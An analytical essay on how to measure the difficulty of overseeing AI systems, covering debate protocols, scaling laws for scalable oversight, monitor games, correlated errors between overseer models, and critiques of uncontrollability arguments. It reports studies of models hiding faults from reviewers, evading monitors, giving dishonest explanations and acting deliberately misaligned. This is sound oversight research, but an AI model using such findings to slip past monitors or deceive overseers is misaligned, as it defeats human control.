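In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score a chain of thought for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer, and for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it. Extra text can improve coverage while reducing legibility. Several frontier models scored well on both, but a language model did the scoring, and the method doesn't test models that are trying to hide something.

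How much a long chain of thought helps also depends on who reads it. An automated monitor can read 10,000 words in seconds, and if it is capable, the extra text may help it miss fewer errors. A person needs about 40 minutes to read that much, so someone with only ten minutes will leave most of it unread.

### More code than people can review

The clearest evidence that behaviour affects human oversight comes from software companies and concerns the amount of output. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

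By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and its own labels attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. It had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. If the 89 per cent also applies to early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer then. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer, a ninefold increase.

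People also looked less closely at what they did review. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

It is less clear whether more faults got through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. As He and colleagues acknowledge, these figures leave out undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study shows that the work of checking grew and that people coped by doing less of it per change. It can't show how much worse the checking became, because nobody planted faults and counted how many the reviewers missed.

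The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on how much its developers could spend on the tools. Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests co-written by people and AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the median gap between these and the AI-assisted ones was 8 percentage points. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

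The extra work at the company He and colleagues studied may not have come from more complex models. Developers' output kept rising as they used the tools more, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of heavier use from that of newer models.

### Measuring the length of a task

Counting steps is a poor way to compare different agents, because one may do in a single command what another does in ten. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It records how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model that succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours.

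In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To compare the newest models on length, an evaluator would need longer tasks and would have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

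The time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs or how much an overseer has to read. An agent might take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person four hours. Reviewing the result may take only a minute if the task was to find one faulty line in a large program, or more than four hours if it was to write a new payment system. A model with a longer time horizon also fails less often on short tasks, so reviewers of those tasks should have fewer faults to find.

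## The case for the gap between overseer and system

A lawyer may find an AI system that drafts contracts easier to review than one that writes software, while a programmer finds the opposite. A measure based only on the two systems ranks them in the same order for both reviewers, so it must be wrong for one of them. This is the best argument for using the capability gap instead, which is the difference in skill at a task between a system and its overseer. On this view, how hard a system is to oversee depends on who oversees it and what help they have.

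### Checking an answer and finding one

An overseer can sometimes check an answer they could not have found themselves. The standard example is the satisfiability problem, mentioned earlier in the results on verifying networks. Suppose a formula has 100 true-or-false variables and 400 clauses of three parts each, and the task is to choose values that make at least one part of every clause true. A person can check a proposed solution by hand in about an hour, at nine seconds a clause. Finding a solution by trying every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰, though modern programs do far better on many formulas.

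The overseer has this advantage only when the system finds a solution. If the system reports that no solution exists, the overseer may have no short evidence to check. The same system can therefore be easy to oversee on one formula and very hard to oversee on another of the same size.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks in a similar way. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but they can recognise a good one. In harder cases they can't judge the result, because it is too difficult to understand or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. For these cases, the paper proposes giving the overseer a second AI system that argues against the first.

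### Debates with a limited judge

In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems called Alice and Bob are asked where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports beforehand or compare every advantage of every destination.

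A novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end and count the score. This could make the move much easier to judge, even though the gap in skill between the novice and AlphaZero is as large as before.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H to work out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can settle. H's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The table shows which questions H can settle with different kinds of help.

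| Help for the judge | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One system proposes x | H accepts q with some x | NP |
| A second system replies with y | Some x makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The systems alternate for many rounds | The first system can always make H accept | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Counting the primes in a huge range is one such problem. In a small example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half, perhaps 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob knows that the second half contains only 10, so he picks it, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. At each stage the judge only has to add and subtract. After at most seven divisions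 a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of 2³⁰⁰ numbers is far too large for any computer to go through, but it takes only 300 divisions.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Debate also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can establish for a particular setting. In their first experiment, which was very small, a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels.

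Later work calculated how much the judge has to read. In a method described by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation made of simple logic gates. Bob either accepts it or names one gate where the output doesn't follow from the inputs. The judge reads Bob's answer, then the output and two inputs of that gate. For a computation with s gates this takes

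log₂ s + 3 bits

or about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. A thousand times more computation costs the judge ten more bits of reading. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, no debate can get by with fewer than log₂ n bits, so this method is close to the best possible for small computations.

This is a strong argument against measuring difficulty by the length of a system's behaviour, provided the overseer has an honest helper who can find the error. In a code review, for example, a second model might claim that one function returns the wrong value, and the first might cite a library's documentation in response. If the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library, the reviewer can settle the matter by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

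### Arguments too long to check

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the error. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does, but to pick the right one he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. He will probably pick a range where Alice is right, and lose.

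Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had already appeared in experiments with debate. An earlier solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For a large program, that would mean documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance.

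In prover–estimator debate, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob no longer has to find the error and instead estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if she correctly identifies the direction of an error in his estimates, and the debate continues with the claim she chose. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

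Suppose that one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will usually choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does so again in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. She therefore gains little reward by hiding an error that she can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates good enough to keep her reward low, using computing power comparable to hers.

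However, honest arguments can now fail if they are too sensitive to small errors. The proof requires stability, which means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose eight out of 12 studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most studies do. If two of the eight, chosen at random, turn out to be flawed, only six still support it, which is not a majority. Each supporting study had a one-in-four chance of being flawed, but the conclusion was certain to fail, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs 100 separate claims all to be true has a ρ of 100, because a single error anywhere defeats it. Bob can beat such an argument even when it is correct. An overseer who uses this method would therefore reject some good work, though Alice needs only one stable way to divide her argument.

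The computation required also rises steeply. It includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The reward an honest Alice can count on is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels, which is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and d is 5. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that for the result to mean anything, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the error he allows, which adds a factor of about 17 million. The guarantee against dishonest arguments is also an average over many questions, so it would give little assurance about an Alice who lies on one question in a million.

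An earlier definition of stability caused a mistake in the paper's main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theory is still developing, but it suggests that the size of the gap matters less than whether the stronger system can divide its work into pieces that a weaker overseer can judge.

### What a gap of 400 points means

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap. They had language models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to stop or catch the other. They rated each model at each role with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and the other side has E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

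1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. It is about 24 per cent at 200 points and 1 per cent at 800.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general skill with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They proposed that as general skill rises, skill at a game first stays flat because the model can't play at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off when the model has nothing more to learn.

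They tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts by saying 1 can always reach 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has discovered this strategy, additional general skill can't improve its play. The ratings followed the expected curve, with some deviations among the weaker models.

The slope of the middle part determines how much a gap in general skill affects oversight. Suppose the system is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general skill, and the two roles would have equal ratings if the same model played both. The table shows the result for different amounts that the system's extra skill adds to its rating at the game.

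| Game points gained per 100 general points | Gap in the game | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 200 | 24% |
| 100 | 400 | 9% |
| 150 | 600 | 3% |

The measured effect of general skill varied a lot. In Mafia, where five villagers try to identify one secret opponent by discussion and voting, general skill helped the villagers more than it helped the opponent. In a game about finding hidden faults in code, it helped the side hiding the faults more than the side looking for them. In debates over one set of questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge. In debates over another set, general skill made little difference to either side.

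### Overseeing in several steps

The study's best-known figures are the overseer's success rates at a general gap of 400 points: 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, and about 10 per cent for the two other games, in which a model tries to get past a monitor. These rates can differ from the formula's 9 per cent because the gap is in general skill and the two roles don't start from equal ratings.

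Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall result for each game.

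Splitting the gap between overseer and system into a chain of smaller steps helps only if the oversight game favours the overseer. Suppose that each point of general skill adds one point to a player's rating in the game, in either role. If overseer and system have equal ratings at equal general skill, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 per cent, of the time. If the overseer instead has an 800-point advantage at equal general skill, one step succeeds about 91 per cent of the time and two steps about 94 per cent.

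The success rate for debate is hardly better than chance, although it is much higher than the rates for the other games. A judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At larger gaps, the success rate for debate settles at around 50 per cent.

Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from fitted lines and did not run the chains. They assumed the steps are independent, but a fault missed at one step might make the next overseer less reliable. The models were also told to play roles in simple games, and may not have behaved as a system with aims of its own would. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the slopes still hold.

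### Several weak overseers and a safe default

A weak overseer may do better by limiting what a strong system is allowed to do than by trying to beat it in an argument. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine several overseers, which can be small models or simple safety checks. At each step, the main agent proposes actions and rates how useful each would be. One of the options is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the default. The program then picks the action with the highest value of

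usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets how cautious it is. For example, an agent might propose rewriting a file, with a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 6, or changing one line, with a usefulness of 7 and a penalty of 1. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The program rewrites the file if λ is 0, changes the line if λ is 1 and does nothing if λ is 8.

The program raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after a harmless one. With a target of 5 per cent harmful outcomes, one harmful outcome raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to be as difficult as possible. In tests on a modified version of SWE-bench, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the target rate. The method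 also worked in a set of text games that record unethical acts.

The capability gap stays the same throughout, so help and a safe default can make up for some of it. But the method needs someone to notice each harmful outcome, because λ rises only after the program registers harm. If none of the overseers scores a harmful action differently from the default, the action's penalty is zero however large λ becomes. The overseers don't need the agent's skill, but for each harmful action, at least one of them must be able to see that it differs from the default.

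### Starting from different beliefs

An overseer and a system can also differ in what they believe at the start. Aran Nayebi has studied how many messages they then need to reach agreement. In Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the parties are people and AI systems who each hold beliefs about which of D possible states a task is in. They take turns to report how good they expect the outcome to be, and rule out states that don't fit what they hear. They agree when their expectations differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For N parties and M tasks, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

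MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term is the communication needed to reach a shared set of starting beliefs. If two parties share those beliefs from the beginning, an older result by Scott Aaronson applies. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives this result as about 1/(δε²) messages, which doesn't depend on the number of states.

Suppose a task has 20 features that can each be present or absent, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, states. With one task and two parties, M and N only contribute constants. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the first formula gives about 1,050,000 + 10,000 messages, and Aaronson's gives about 1,000. Adding another feature would double the 1,050,000 and leave the 10,000 and the 1,000 unchanged. Both formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the number of messages grows but can't predict how many a real conversation would take.

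The million messages are also an upper limit. They are enough, but the parties may not need that many. Nayebi's general lower limit, which holds for every method of communication, doesn't contain D. A lower limit that does contain it applies only to a particular class of methods, in which each bit of a message shifts the evidence by a limited amount and the parties first work out a common set of beliefs by a standard procedure. For two parties and one task, it is of the order of

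Dν + log(1/ε)

where ν is the distance between their starting beliefs. If ν is zero, the number of states drops out. If ν is 0.5, a million states contribute about 500,000. For these methods, the complexity of the task and the gap between the parties multiply each other, so an evaluator who measured only one of them could be badly wrong about the cost.

Rare events also add a lot of work. If the parties learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and those beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million event, they may need around a million samples before the first message. Nayebi concludes that overseers of very large tasks should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety. Structure in the task can also help a great deal. If the outcome depends on only three of the 20 features, and everyone knows which three, there are only eight combinations to discuss.

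The model assumes that nobody lies. Its definition of agreement doesn't require anyone to be right, so it counts as a success when an overseer comes to share a system's mistaken expectation.

### Is the gap just another name for the difficulty?

A gap measured by how often an overseer misses a system's faults can't also explain why the overseer misses them. The Elo ratings for each game have this problem because Engels and colleagues calculated them from the results of the games. A low chance of winning at a 400-point gap in game skill therefore largely restates those results. The Chatbot Arena ratings avoid this circularity because they come from outside the games, but the same gap in them goes with different results in different games. To predict the result, an evaluator also needs the slopes and starting points for that task, which so far come only from running the oversight.

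The gap is harder to define when the overseer has help. For example, a novice who watches two copies of AlphaZero play each other plays poorly but has excellent evidence. If we leave out the help, the gap is huge even though the oversight is easy. If we include it, we have to rate the novice and the two copies together, and the obvious way to do that is to measure how well they oversee. The gap also has little to do with some kinds of correction, such as closing an agent's email account.

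I agree that the difficulty of oversight depends on both the overseer and the system, but the difference in their skill is too crude a measure of how they relate. The clearest reason is that two equally skilled models can make the same mistakes or different ones.

### When overseer and system make the same mistakes

Suppose a system gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong, and an overseer model flags every answer that differs from its own. The table compares two overseers. One is as accurate as the system but shares eight of its ten mistakes. The other is much less accurate, but its mistakes are independent of the system's.

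| Overseer | Its own wrong answers | Faults missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled, similar mistakes | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Weaker, unrelated mistakes | 30 | At most 3 | 27 |

The weaker overseer misses fewer faults despite the larger gap, but raises far more false alarms. Choosing an overseer by skill alone would mean choosing the stronger one, which misses most of the faults.

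*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. When models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Different models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, replacing an old overseer with a newer one would narrow the gap in skill but might remove some of the differences that made the old one useful.

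The overlap can be large even between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the models' errors are about the same size, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, within the usual range for human forecasters, the reduction would be 53 per cent. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

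Multiple-choice questions are a stricter test because two models must choose the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often this happens when models answer difficult science questions five times each. It compares that count with the number expected from the models' error rates and the popularity of each wrong answer. The paper reports that estimated differences in how models produce their answers predict this overlap. An evaluator could use these estimates to look for a suitable overseer before testing every pair.

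How an overseer sets up a check also affects how many errors the check shares with the system. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into precise formal requirements. If two translations agree, they are more likely to be right, unless both contain the same mistake. On one set of tasks, the rate of shared mistakes was about 10 per cent when both translations used the same formal language and about 6 per cent when they used different ones. On another set, the rate fell from about 25 to 22 per cent. Both comparisons used the same models, so a difference in skill can't explain the improvement.

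## Arguments that change the meaning of "complexity" midway

The candidate measures put even very simple systems in different orders, and so do the four jobs of an overseer. Consider five systems:

- The lookup table holds a million yes-or-no answers that follow no pattern.
- The hash function is SHA-256.
- The deep linear network has ten layers, each with 1,000 by 1,000 weights. It has learned to double every number in a list of 1,000.
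- The thermostat has two settings, a target temperature and a margin. It heats a building where people keep opening windows and moving partitions.
- The agent is a large language model with an email account and access to a company's files.

The overseer is always the same programmer, who has a laptop and can read all the code and weights. Predicting means learning what the system is about to face and forecasting its response without running it. Checking means judging a single output. Correcting means making one exception without changing any other response, using only the system's own entries, settings, weights or instructions.

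In the table, 1 marks the least complex system or the easiest job. An equals sign marks a tie, and † marks a ranking based on judgement. Intrinsic dimension has no row because it depends on the retraining task as well as the system.

| | Lookup table | Hash function | Linear network | Thermostat | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Effective dimensionality | 2= | none | 2= | 1 | 4† |
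| Learning coefficient | 2= | none | 2= | 1 | 4† |
| Description length | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5† |
| Environment (feedback) | 1= | 1= | 1= | 4† | 5† |
| Behaviour (steps per task) | 1= | 1= | 1= | 4† | 5† |
| Capability gap | 1=† | 1= | 1= | 1= | 5† |
| **Predicting** | 4= | 4= | 1 | 2† | 3† |
| **Checking** | 4† | 1= | 1= | 1=† | 5† |
| **Understanding** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5† |
| **Correcting** | 1 | 3= | 3= | 3= | 2† |

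The linear network has the second-highest parameter count and the shortest description. Its ten layers multiply together into a single 1,000-by-1,000 table of numbers, and the data determine all million of them. The effective dimensionality is therefore close to a million if α is small, and the learning coefficient is 500,000. If training had set each of the lookup table's million entries as a separate weight, the table would have the same two figures. Yet one sentence describes everything the network does, while the shortest description of the table is about a million bits long. (The hash function has no trained weights, so neither measure applies to it.)

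The agent ranks first on every measure except difficulty of prediction, where it ranks third. Without running the hash function, nobody can predict any bit of its output better than chance, and the same is true of an entry in the table. A regular user of the agent can usually predict its behavior better than chance. If the programmer may run the systems first, the order changes again, because the hash function and the table always give the same output for the same input and the agent may not.

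Ranking the systems by how easily they can be corrected reverses the order even more. The table can be corrected by flipping one entry. The linear network can't make an exception for one list, because its response to any list is the sum of its responses to the parts. A thermostat with two settings can't be set to stay off on Sundays. The agent can be told never to email a particular customer, although it may not always comply.

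The order in two rows depends heavily on what we count. The environment row ranks systems by feedback, meaning how much a system's actions affect what it encounters next. If it ranked them by the number of possible inputs, the hash function would come above the thermostat, since it accepts almost any file. Description length gives exactly the same order as the understanding row, partly because that row is based on how much the programmer has to read.

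An agent is more complex than a thermostat in every sense, and also harder to check and understand. Because this comparison seems to support every measure of complexity at once, it is easy to start an argument with one meaning of "complex" and finish with another.

### Billions of weights, so no explanation

An argument from size might go like this:

1. A language model has 100 billion weights.
2. Any of them can affect what it does.
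3. So a full explanation of the model has to account for 100 billion numbers.
4. Nobody can take in that many numbers.
5. So nobody can understand the model.

The meaning of "complexity" changes at step 3, from the number of weights to the length of a description of what the model does. All 10 million weights of the linear network affect its output, but "it doubles every number" fully describes what it does. To repair the argument, we have to add the premise that no description much shorter than the list of weights reproduces the model's behaviour.

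That is true of the lookup table and partly plausible for language models. Suppose a model has learned ten million unrelated facts that take 20 bits each to state. A full account then needs at least 200 million bits, which is a tiny fraction of the size of the weights. Reading it at 1,500 bits a minute would still take more than a working year. The repaired argument therefore makes a good case that nobody can hold a full account of such a model in mind. But an overseer may only want to know when the model will delete a file, and most of the facts may be irrelevant to that.

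Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, make a more careful argument that doesn't count weights. They hold that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent. Several simpler explanations will fit the same decision, so a dishonest system can give the one that looks best. For example, a bank's system might refuse someone a loan because they live in a poor district, but give their low income as the reason.

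An overseer can test this by changing the address and running the system again. Brcic and Yampolskiy's result does not rule out such tests, since it holds only "without some further assumptions". Their argument still holds when the overseer sees only past decisions and the system's own account of them. They also list a stronger claim, that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. They mark it as unproven because the argument for it treats an explanation as a formal proof.

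### Simple solutions, good or bad

According to the volume law, learning favours solutions with many nearby weight settings that are almost as good. People often call these solutions simple, and two opposite arguments can start from that description.

| Step | Hopeful version | Worried version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training favours solutions that fill a lot of weight space. | The same. |
| 2 | These solutions are simple. | The same. |
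| 3 | People can understand simple things. | Harmful goals are simpler than good ones, which need many exceptions. |
| 4 | So people can oversee trained networks. | So training favours harmful goals. |

At step 2, "simple" means that a solution fills a lot of the weight space of a particular network design, but at step 3 it means that a person can describe the solution briefly. "Get the highest score" is only four words long because the reader already knows what a score is, and we can't tell from its length how much weight space a network with that goal would fill.

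Both versions need the premise that solutions filling more of weight space also have shorter descriptions in human terms. This is close to the extra assumption Skalse pointed out. Of the experiments on the learning coefficient, only the comparison of attention heads in two-layer models tested this premise for the descriptions an overseer would use.

If the premise is true, both conclusions could be true, since a simple harmful goal would be easy to understand once found. But the hopeful version still fails, because a system can be easy to describe and hard to test, like the file-deleting assistant with the hashed trigger. The worried version remains a hypothesis, but it also needs evidence that harmful goals fill more of weight space than good ones, and so far Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have offered only indirect evidence.

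The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a related argument about models that learn to imitate human decisions:

1. A model trained with a preference for simplicity should learn roughly how people reach their decisions.
2. People reach decisions partly by planning, so the model will learn to plan.
3. It won't learn exactly the right process.
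4. So it might plan towards the wrong ends and be dangerous.

Simplicity plays a smaller part in this argument. It explains why the model would learn to plan, which is plausible because a method for making a million decisions takes less space than a list of them. But the errors at step 3 could be in the model's skill rather than its aims. A model that imitates doctors might misjudge how fast a drug works and still plan for the patient's recovery. The argument also needs the premise that some errors affect the aims, which no measure of simplicity can show.

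### Minds with more states

Some people argue that an overseer can't control a system that has more internal states than the overseer has. Yampolskiy provides both halves of this argument in different parts of his paper. In one, he reasons that some possible minds have so many more states than a human mind that no person could ever fully understand them. He appeals to the pigeonhole principle, by which ten pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only nine. In the other, he writes that people can't model superintelligent systems, "which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control". Put together, the argument is:

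1. A human mind has a finite number of states.
2. Some possible AI systems have far more.
3. So a person can't have a separate mental state for each state of such a system.
4. So a person can't model it.
5. A controller must contain a model of what it controls.
6. So a person can't control it.

Step 3 is correct, but "model" changes meaning between steps 4 and 5. At step 4, a model has a separate state for every state of the system. Step 5 comes from the good regulator theorem, which Ashby proved with Roger Conant. Yampolskiy quotes a wording in which the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, so that their states match one to one. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the theorem requires only a homomorphism, which can merge many states of the system into one. The thermostat, for example, uses one state to represent every arrangement of people, windows and weather that leaves the room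 too cold.

The theorem also covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a merely adequate regulator may not need such a model.

People routinely control things that have too many states to take in. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. Its owner can close a program in a second, even though reading out a single state of that memory at 1,500 bits a minute would take about 174 years without a break.

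The argument can be repaired by counting the situations that call for different responses instead of the system's internal states. If there are more of these situations than responses the overseer can choose between, the overseer can't handle them all properly. This is a sound application of Ashby's law, but it rules out perfect oversight only for some tasks, such as reviewing a fast, error-prone agent one question at a time. It doesn't support a general claim about large minds and small ones.

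### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy argues for a much broader conclusion, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger wants it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
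- Under delegated control, the passenger doesn't give an order, and the car stops at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good.

His case then has roughly these steps:

1. Full control means that people are both safe and in charge, with certainty.
2. None of the four kinds of control guarantees both.
3. Proven results in control theory, cybernetics and computer science also rule out complete control.
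4. So nobody can fully control advanced AI.
5. Where human survival is at stake, partial control isn't enough.
6. So nobody can safely control advanced AI.

For explicit control, step 2 rests on a paradox. Someone orders the system to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. The logic is fine, but it proves very little. He and Brcic had already noted in a survey published the year before that the proof works "under degenerate conditions" and covers only explicit control. It would apply equally to people, and even to a person's control over themselves, yet a manager who shouts "Disobey!" at an employee hasn't lost control of the employee's work.

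Step 3 relies on results with quite different assumptions.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability and unobservability | Reaching or inferring every state of certain systems | Control of other systems, or of the states that matter |
| Good regulator theorem | An optimal regulator of the simplest kind that isn't a model of the system | A regulator that is good enough |
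| Law of requisite variety | A steady outcome with too few responses | Control where many disturbances need the same response |
| Ashby's limit on error-driven regulators | Perfect regulation by a device that reacts only to errors | Regulation with small errors |
| Rice's theorem | A single procedure that judges every program correctly | A proof about one program |
| Unpredictability | Forecasting every action of a smarter system exactly | Good forecasts of many outcomes |

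The limit on error-driven regulators illustrates the gap between perfect and adequate control. A thermostat responds to an open window only after the room gets colder. If it kept the temperature perfectly steady, it would have no information to act on, so its control can't be perfect. It is still adequate, because a drift of half a degree does no harm.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. His proof supposes that a person could predict every decision of such a system. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of the system as smarter than any human. However, someone can predict a program's decisions by running a copy of it, even if they couldn't reach those decisions unaided.

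The result also allows imperfect forecasts. A beginner watching a champion chess program play a club player can't predict the program's next move, but can give the program a 99 per cent chance of winning. If the program wins, the squared error of that forecast is 0.0001. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

"Complexity" means something different in almost every row of the table. The law of requisite variety concerns the number of disturbances, and the unpredictability result concerns a difference in intelligence. Rice's theorem does not depend on size, and the "Disobey!" paradox applies to anything that takes orders. These results don't share a property that increases as AI systems become more advanced, so they can't be combined into a proof that advanced AI is uncontrollable while simpler programs are not. Yet Yampolskiy says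 that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

The results do support step 4, if "fully" means perfectly. Yampolskiy needs step 5 to get from there to step 6, and his defence of step 5 is his strongest reply to critics. He writes that for risks to human existence, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He argues that people may get only one chance with a superintelligent system, and that a defender has to protect every point because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

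Taken literally, step 5 is too strong. If control has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of disaster within a century is about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance within a century is about 0.01 per cent. Both kinds of control are imperfect, but the second is much safer. Yampolskiy seems to accept this in his conclusion, where he writes that "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts".

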